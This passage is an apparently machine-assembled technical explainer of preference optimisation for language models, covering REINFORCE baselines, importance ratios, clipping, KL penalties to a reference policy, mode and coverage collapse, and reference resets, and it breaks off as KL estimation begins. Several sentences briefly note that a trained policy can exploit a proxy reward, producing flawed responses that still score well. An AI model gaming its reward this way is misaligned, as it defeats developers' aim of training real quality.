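# Objectives and constraints in preference optimisation: KL penalties, clipping and group-relative advantages

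## How language models are trained on preferences and rewards

Developers first train a large language model on a huge collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues any text it receives, whether or not the continuation is useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the untuned model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009.

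Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then learns from judgements of which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is correct. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgements, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and RLVR is the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

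The best-known algorithms for this stage are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, sorts the techniques for stabilising reinforcement learning into three groups: ways to make the training signal less noisy, limits on the size of each update, and penalties on distance from a fixed starting model. The last two serve different purposes but are easy to confuse, because both compare the model with an older copy of itself. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

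### Policies, preference pairs and rewards

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the action is a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes that response. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

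A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

This problem is simpler than the one a robot or a game player faces. Lambert points out that the prompts come from a dataset, that a response does not determine the next prompt, and that one score usually covers the whole response. Models that use tools over many turns are the exception. Some algorithms still treat each token as a separate action, as PPO usually does.

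RLHF derives the score from preference pairs, because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The user prefers another model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

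To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses of equal quality each have a 50% chance of winning. A quality difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

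A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The loss is about 0.13 when the network scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores the preferred response 2 points lower. One ranking can supply many pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

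Liu and colleagues stress that this loss depends only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and a 3 on one prompt is not evidence of a better answer than a 1 on another. Any sensible training method has to compare responses to the same prompt, which is one reason the choice of comparison gets so much attention.

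A verifier replaces the learned score with a check. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the answer and compares it with 77. In his other example, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it on inputs with known outputs. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. The term "verifier" also covers trained models that judge whether an answer is correct.

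Either way, the training score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality developers want. A verifier reduces the difference between the two but doesn't eliminate it, because the program that checks for 77 will give full marks to a response that reached 77 by bad reasoning.

### The policy gradient

Once there is a reward, the natural aim is to make it as high as possible on average:

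$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

(The average also runs over prompts, which the notation leaves out.) Training a neural network means computing the gradient of the objective, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Here the weights affect the reward only by changing which responses are likely, so the gradient has to pass through the probabilities. Written as a sum over all possible responses, it takes one line:

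$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, but the last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so it can be estimated from a sample.

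The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples a response, scores it, and moves the model's weights in the direction that makes the response more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update splits into one term per token. In the basic version, every term is multiplied by the same score.

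The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In a toy example, a policy has two equally likely responses, A and B, and a single weight that raises the probability of A at the expense of B. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If A receives a reward of 10 and B a reward of 9, a sample of A produces an update of $+5$ and a sample of B produces $-4.5$. The average, $+0.25$, is the true gradient, but each sample is off by 19 times that amount, and half of the samples move the weight in the wrong direction.

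The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. With $b = 9.5$, response A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and response B gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. The average has not moved and the noise has gone. (It vanishes completely only because the example is so small. With real models a baseline reduces it.)

The average stays put for any baseline that does not depend on which response the model sampled. The subtracted term contributes

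$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The baseline may therefore vary from prompt to prompt, which also disposes of the arbitrary zero point of a reward model. The difference $A = r - b$ is the advantage: how much better this response did than the comparison. PPO, RLOO and GRPO all estimate an advantage and differ in where they get $b$.

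### Importance ratios and KL divergence

The derivation above assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Strictly, each batch is therefore valid for only one update, because the update changes the model. Generating new responses for every update takes a lot of compute, especially for reasoning models, whose answers can run to 100,000 tokens, so developers would like to make several updates from one batch.

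They can do so by reweighting. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the batch. The importance ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

or the same fraction for a single token. If a token had probability 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.25 now, its ratio is 1.25. Multiplying each advantage by the ratio of its response corrects for the fact that the old policy would have produced that response more or less often than the current one. Over a whole response the token ratios multiply, and small changes add up quickly: a hundred tokens at 1.01 each give a response ratio of 2.7. PPO and GRPO normally use the ratio of each token separately, which avoids these large products at the price of an incomplete correction, since it ignores any change in the chance of reaching that point in the text.

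The reweighted estimate is reliable only while the ratios stay near 1, but an unconstrained optimiser will push them away from 1 to increase the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, gives this as the reason for limiting how much moving the ratio can improve the objective.

A ratio describes one token or one response. To compare two whole distributions, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

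$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If the current policy assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two responses, and an earlier policy assigned 0.5 to each, the KL divergence of the current policy from the earlier one is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in this example gives about 0.22. A formula must therefore specify both which policies it compares and their order.

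### Three policies

Three versions of the model appear in these formulas.

The current policy $\pi_\theta$ is the one whose weights training is changing. It differs after every update.

The rollout policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. It generated the current batch of responses, or rollouts, and its probabilities form the denominator of the importance ratio. When the batch is used up, the trainer copies the current weights into $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and generates a new batch.

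The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model from the start of reinforcement learning, and in the standard set-up it never changes. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) distinguishes this fixed reference from the old policy, which is updated for each new round of data.

Suppose a run processes 1,000 batches and makes four updates on each. The current policy's weights change 4,000 times, the rollout policy's weights change at most 1,000 times, and the reference policy's weights stay fixed. On the first update of each batch, the current and rollout policies are identical, so every probability ratio between them equals 1.

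In practice, the policy that generates responses can differ from the policy being trained for several reasons, which *Router Drift Control* (2026) lists. One is that training makes several updates on the same batch. Many systems also keep generating during training, so some responses come from weights that are several updates old. Generation and training often run on separate software too, which can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the discrepancy into two factors, a mismatch ratio and an update ratio. Suppose a token has probability 0.20 in the generation software and 0.21 in the training software with the same weights, then 0.25 in the training software after an update. The mismatch ratio is 0.21/0.20, or 1.05, and the update ratio is 0.25/0.21, or about 1.19. Their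 product is the 1.25 from the earlier example. PPO's limit is meant for the update ratio.

Papers use the same terms for different policies. *Jackpot* (2026) uses "reference policy" for the policy in the denominator of PPO's ratio, which most authors call the old policy. Schulman and colleagues tested a version of PPO with a KL penalty whose coefficient is $\beta$, as in RLHF papers, but their penalty measures distance from the previous policy. Their experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, so there was no pretrained language model to stay close to. Readers therefore need to check which policy a paper's "KL penalty" refers to before drawing conclusions from it.

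### Two kinds of constraint

The reference constraint limits how far training may end from where it began. Its usual form is a penalty inside the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty changes which policy is optimal, so it would still matter with a perfect optimiser and unlimited data. It is used because the reward is only a proxy for response quality. A model that drifts far enough from the reference may produce bad responses that score well, or lose abilities it had at the start.

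The update limit restricts how far the policy may move from the rollout policy before fresh data arrive, because old samples are a poor guide to a policy that has moved away from them. It does not change the reward or the final goal. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, imposes the limit directly by keeping the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ below a threshold $\delta$ (*Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, 2026). PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the importance ratio, which removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range.

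An update limit and a reference penalty cannot replace each other. An update limit restricts the change in each batch but not the total change over many batches. If it lets the probability of a stock phrase grow by at most a fifth per batch, a phrase that starts at 0.01 can still reach 0.38 after twenty batches. A reference penalty does not prevent a first step that is far too large, because the policy and the reference coincide at the start of a run, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero.

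The importance of the update limit and the reference penalty depends on the set-up. In *Lecture 3* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the two layers non-redundant. In the textbook itself, Lambert thinks PPO's built-in limit matters far less for language models than for agents that learn from scratch, because language models start from a strong pretrained policy and often have a KL penalty already. Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends largely on the number of updates per batch. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that with a single update on fresh responses, the clipped gradient is the same as the plain policy gradient. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took four rounds of updates per batch at its two smaller sizes and one at its largest. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, takes sixteen, so the limit does have an effect there. The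 case for the reference penalty depends instead on how far one trusts the reward, and many RLVR recipes drop the penalty.

Each of the four algorithms combines these choices, which are easy to change separately. Clipping, for example, works with any advantage estimate, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) defines GRPO without the division by the standard deviation that most descriptions include. DPO is somewhat different because it derives its loss from the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective above and needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model. The table gives the usual form of each algorithm.

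| Method | Data source | Baseline | Update limit | Reference constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Responses from the rollout policy, with scores from a reward model or verifier | Learned value model, which predicts future reward at each token | Clipped importance ratio | KL penalty, usually subtracted from the reward |
| RLOO | Several responses per prompt, with scores as in PPO | Average reward of the other responses in the group | None | KL penalty, usually subtracted from the reward |
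| GRPO | Several responses per prompt, with scores as in PPO | Group mean; the result is then divided by the group's standard deviation | Clipped importance ratio | KL penalty in the loss, optional |
| DPO | Preference pairs, usually a fixed set | None; the loss compares the two responses in a pair | None | Built into the loss through $\beta$ and the reference policy |

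## The KL penalty that keeps a model close to its reference

For a single prompt, and with the prompt left out of the notation, the penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This divergence is the reverse KL because the current policy comes first, whereas the forward KL puts the reference first. The reverse KL averages over responses from the current policy, so it becomes large when the policy often writes something the reference would almost never write. It increases much less when the policy stops writing something the reference would write. For example, if the reference gives a certain response 10% of the time, a policy that never gives it and scales up the others proportionally has a divergence of only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11.

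### The optimal policy

If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the best one has an exact formula. The first step is to write the objective as a single sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

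$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

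The highest achievable value, $\beta \log Z$, depends only on the reference and the rewards, so developers can estimate it before training starts. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate it from eight reference responses per prompt and use the estimate as the baseline in their algorithm, A\*-PO.

Take three responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the rewards multiply these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, gives the optimum of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Its divergence from the reference is

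$$0.28 \ln\frac{0.28}{0.6} + 0.38 \ln\frac{0.38}{0.3} + 0.34 \ln\frac{0.34}{0.1} \approx 0.30$$

At $\beta = 0.2$ the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, and C takes nearly everything.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
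| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As $\beta$ falls, the most likely response changes from A to B at about 1.44 and from B to C at about 0.91. The reward and $\beta$ enter the formula only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A published value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

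### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence the reward gives about each response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior favours A, the evidence favours C, and $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that the update is modest when the penalty is strong, which here means when $\beta$ is large.

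Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the objective should include the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. They point out that better exploration would not help, since the optimum is the same however thoroughly one searches. A perfect reward would not help either, because a language model that could produce only the single best response would be a poor language model. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task such as summarising a document, where one best answer might seem enough, because it also shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often of poor quality.

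The Bayesian reading separates two ways training can fail. The posterior may describe the behaviour developers want badly, or training may not get close to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues concede that this reading offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern Anthropic researchers found in 2022.

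### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes this claim formally, arguing that the policy cannot collapse onto a few responses because the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference does. The formula for $\pi^*$ confirms the premise, but the conclusion is much too strong, because those probabilities can be tiny. At $\beta = 0.2$, response A has a probability of 0.0003, so it would appear about three times in 10,000 samples.

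GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the optimum by comparing two responses at a time. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

Suppose the reference assigns two responses equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the optimum makes the higher-scoring response $e^{100}$ times more likely, a factor of about $10^{43}$. Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie exactly, so the optimum effectively gives a single answer per prompt. This would happen even with a perfect optimiser.

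Verifiers usually give all correct answers the same reward, so the exponential factor in the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is 1. Suppose that B and C are both correct, with reward 1, and A is wrong, with reward 0. The optimum keeps B three times as likely as C at every value of $\beta$, so weakening the penalty doesn't raise C's probability relative to B's. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities of A, B and C approach 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

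How bad this is depends on what "diversity" means. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability, and the optimum fails that standard whenever the reference gives one correct answer a much higher probability than the others. A weaker requirement is that training keep the reference's proportions among answers with equal reward, which the optimum does exactly. Their paper's title therefore describes small differences in reward under a weak penalty better than it describes tied rewards, where the optimum only preserves the reference's existing imbalance.

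Their experiment with tied rewards suggests that training itself also narrows the output. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The optimum cannot account for the runs that settled on 2, because with tied rewards it would still favour 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty can counteract but not remove, and only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare good outcomes count for more.

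Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. RLVR commonly makes models better at answering on the first attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes much of this to the reverse KL, which is called "mode-seeking" because it only lightly penalises a policy that covers one peak of a distribution and misses the others. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) give a similar diagnosis in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that the mode-seeking intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly reaches it under either direction of the KL.

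Changing the direction of the penalty does change the target, though. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the original A, B and C at $\beta = 0.2$, this gives about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88. Response A keeps 6% of the probability, compared with 0.03% under the reverse KL. At $\beta = 0.001$, A and B still have 0.0003 each, whereas under the reverse KL they would effectively never be sampled. Inferior answers therefore disappear more slowly under the forward KL as $\beta$ falls. But when rewards tie, the forward KL also keeps the reference's proportions, so it doesn't help rare correct answers.

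The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to alter the rewards so that the optimum becomes the distribution one wants. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the good response $z$ with the highest reference probability and gives every other good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

With B and C both correct and $\beta = 0.2$, the reward for C rises from 1 to 1.22, and the optimum gives B and C just under 50% each. In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to produce both numbers at nearly equal rates. The effect was weaker on open-ended chat, where the average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after RLOO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after the two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Ordinary training had barely reduced diversity on this measure, and MARA did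 no better than the baselines on a measure based on meaning.

This is consistent with Lambert's argument that the reverse KL preserves what a model already knows. He is referring to abilities outside the training task, which a policy trained on its own responses can keep while it shifts probability towards better answers. For example, a model can give the same answer every time to one algebra problem and still know French history.

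### Coverage collapse

So far the question has been whether the optimum is a good target. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask whether training gets there in a reasonable time. They measure a policy by its coverage. For each prompt, let $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ be the set of responses with the highest possible reward. Then

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

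The quantity $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so smaller values are better. A policy that produces the best answer half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another has $\mathcal{C}_\pi = (2 + 100)/2 = 51$.

A simple method is to draw $N$ responses from the base model and keep the best. How well this works depends on the base model's coverage, since the chance of missing an optimal response is at most $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/N$. Reinforcement learning uses far more compute but may not make equally good use of a capable base model, because it learns from the current policy's responses and so depends on the coverage of a policy that keeps changing.

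Their main negative result is that this coverage can collapse while the average reward rises. The theorem concerns plain REINFORCE with exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. For any target accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1, and a base model that gives an optimal response at least one time in six. The policy has a separate adjustable weight for each response. Before it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward and stays there, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ grows to $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}))$, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor in the exponent, and the number of steps grows at least in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_\pi$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by four roughly squares $\mathcal{C}_\pi$. The result holds for every learning rate up to 1/5, both without a KL penalty and with a penalty of any strength towards the base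 model.

The best response can lose probability even under an algorithm that rewards it most. Suppose a wrong answer, a good answer and the best answer have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.9 and 1, so the average reward is 0.82. In this kind of policy, the gradient for each response's weight is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which gives −0.082, +0.064 and +0.018. The good answer's weight rises most because the policy samples it eight times as often as the best answer. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a response becomes more likely only if its weight rises faster than the probability-weighted average, here 0.045. The best answer's weight rises more slowly than that, so it becomes rarer even though the average reward goes up. In this example the loss is small and temporary. In the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, the loss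 is exponential, and the best response becomes so rare that almost no gradient remains to bring it back.

A strong penalty towards the base model would prevent this, but it would also keep the final policy from reaching a high reward. In the A, B, C example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ earned only 1.06 out of a possible 2. To allow a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that small has little effect until a response has almost vanished. The penalty works as though it added $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ to the reward of each response. With $\beta = 0.001$, a response that has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability gets a bonus of 0.007.

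### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' solution is to keep the penalty strong and move the reference. At the start of each training round, the current policy becomes the new reference, and the policy then improves under a strong penalty for moving away from it. They call the scheme approximate policy mirror descent.

If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the multipliers accumulate, and after $T$ rounds the policy is

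$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

Five rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore produce the same policy as a single round at $\beta = 0.2$. In the A, B, C example, the probability of C, the best response, rises from 0.10 to 0.34, 0.66, 0.86, 0.95 and finally 0.98 over the five rounds.

Resetting the reference means the penalty no longer keeps the model near its starting point. After five resets the policy is 2.18 away from the original reference, the same distance as with the weak penalty, and more rounds move it farther away. A reference that resets regularly works much like an update limit. Resets also don't increase diversity at the optimum, since they lead to the same concentrated policy as a weaker penalty.

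In practice no round reaches its optimum exactly, but Huang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable. If each round ends close enough to its own target, the final reward is within $\beta \log(2\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/T$ of the maximum, and on most prompts every intermediate policy produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. This result holds for any kind of policy, but it assumes that each round gets close enough. Proving that gradient steps achieve this is harder, and they do so only for softmax linear policies, in which the network's internal features stay fixed, training adjusts one layer of weights on top, and the reward is a linear function of the same features. For these policies, a version of PPO without clipping needs a number of steps that grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ rather than exponentially. For a clipped version with more general policies,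 they bound the number of samples but assume that each round's optimisation problem is solved.

Training a language model also changes its features. The theory treats a response as one indivisible choice and covers only single answers, not multi-step tool use. The negative theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a fixed reference can lead to collapse, but not how often this happens in real training. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in more complex settings, but they illustrate it by simulating a modified version of the constructed problem.

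### Dropping the penalty, or keeping it with resets

Developers who set $\beta$ to zero when training reasoning models usually cite *DAPO* (2025), by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which gives the argument in a few sentences. In RLHF the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from where it started. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far, so the restriction is unnecessary. DAPO also uses a rule to check answers, which removes the worry about exploiting a learned reward model. (Whether a KL penalty prevents such exploitation in the first place is a separate question.)

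The argument is plausible, but the results do not test it. DAPO raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 with ordinary GRPO to 50. The breakdown of that gain lists five other changes, such as a higher upper clipping limit, but not the removal of the penalty.

Other papers test the penalty directly, and most find small differences in both directions. *iGRPO* (2026) tried several values of $\beta$ for a GRPO variant. The best average, 70.23%, came at $\beta = 0.0001$, but the gap was small enough that the final recipe drops the penalty to save computation. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty raised GRPO's average accuracy from 53.37 to 53.97 but lowered that of the paper's own method from 54.13 to 53.31. Because the effect changes sign between two similar algorithms, it is probably mostly noise.

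*AGPO* (2026) reports a more regular pattern on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with accuracy falling as the penalty increased. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30.1% with no penalty, 29.2% at $\beta = 0.0005$ and 28.5% at $\beta = 0.001$, and the other four benchmarks showed the same order. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts hardly changed, so the penalty did not increase diversity at these strengths. The paper's explanation is that AGPO depends less on the penalty than GRPO or PPO because it learns mainly from wrong answers. However, performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

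*APO* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a model that handles images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, at most points during training. Later its score began to fall, while the model with the penalty kept improving. The model with the penalty also did consistently better on general benchmarks. Mathematics scores from a short run could therefore mislead a developer into dropping the penalty.

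*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapses without its KL term when rewards are sparse. In those experiments, training starts from scratch with no separate reference model, and the KL term measures distance from the rollout policy. The finding shows that some limit on each update is necessary when training reuses a batch, but it is not evidence for or against keeping a model close to its starting point.

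NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) makes the fullest case for keeping the penalty. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight consecutive runs, with $\beta = 0.0001$. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy and restarted the optimiser. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same technique under the name ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). It explains that with a fixed reference, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL divergence grows until it dominates the objective. NVIDIA's team accept DAPO's argument against the penalty for base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, but their own model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it was a starting point worth staying near.

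They report that without the penalty, entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The small penalty reduced this drop, as did DAPO's higher clipping limit and a bonus for entropy. They also found that when they extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly fell, whereas a second run that started with a reset kept improving. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on programming over its starting point.

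These results are better evidence for the whole recipe than for any one part of it. Every reset of the reference also restarted the optimiser, which could have fixed the instability by itself. Later runs added new training data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the group size for a time and lengthened the context. Nobody restarted the optimiser without resetting the reference, so the effect of the reference resets alone is unknown.

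The value of $\beta$ is another reason for caution. At 0.0001, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{10{,}000}$, so the optimum is practically the same as with no penalty. If such a weak penalty preserves entropy, it must do so by changing the course of training. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL's experience as consistent with their theory, but their guarantee for clipped PPO sets $\beta$ equal to the largest possible reward, which is 10,000 times larger than 0.0001 if that reward is 1. Their proposal to combine a strong penalty with regular resets is therefore still mostly untested at the strength their proofs require.

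A fixed reference can also work well without resets. A\*-PO keeps its original reference, uses no clipping, and trains by fitting each response's log-probability ratio to its reward minus the estimated $\beta \log Z$. Brantley and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, provided the base model has some minimum chance of solving each problem. On a standard set of mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2%, against 73.2% for GRPO and 74.4% for PPO. It ended at a KL divergence of 0.078 from the reference, less than half of GRPO's 0.172, after about half the training time. At 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy matched GRPO's. These runs were much shorter than NVIDIA's, so they don't show whether a fixed reference would eventually limit the model, but staying close to the reference did not reduce accuracy in runs of this length.

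## How the KL penalty is estimated and applied

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over whole responses exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens. The divergence does split into a sum over token positions:

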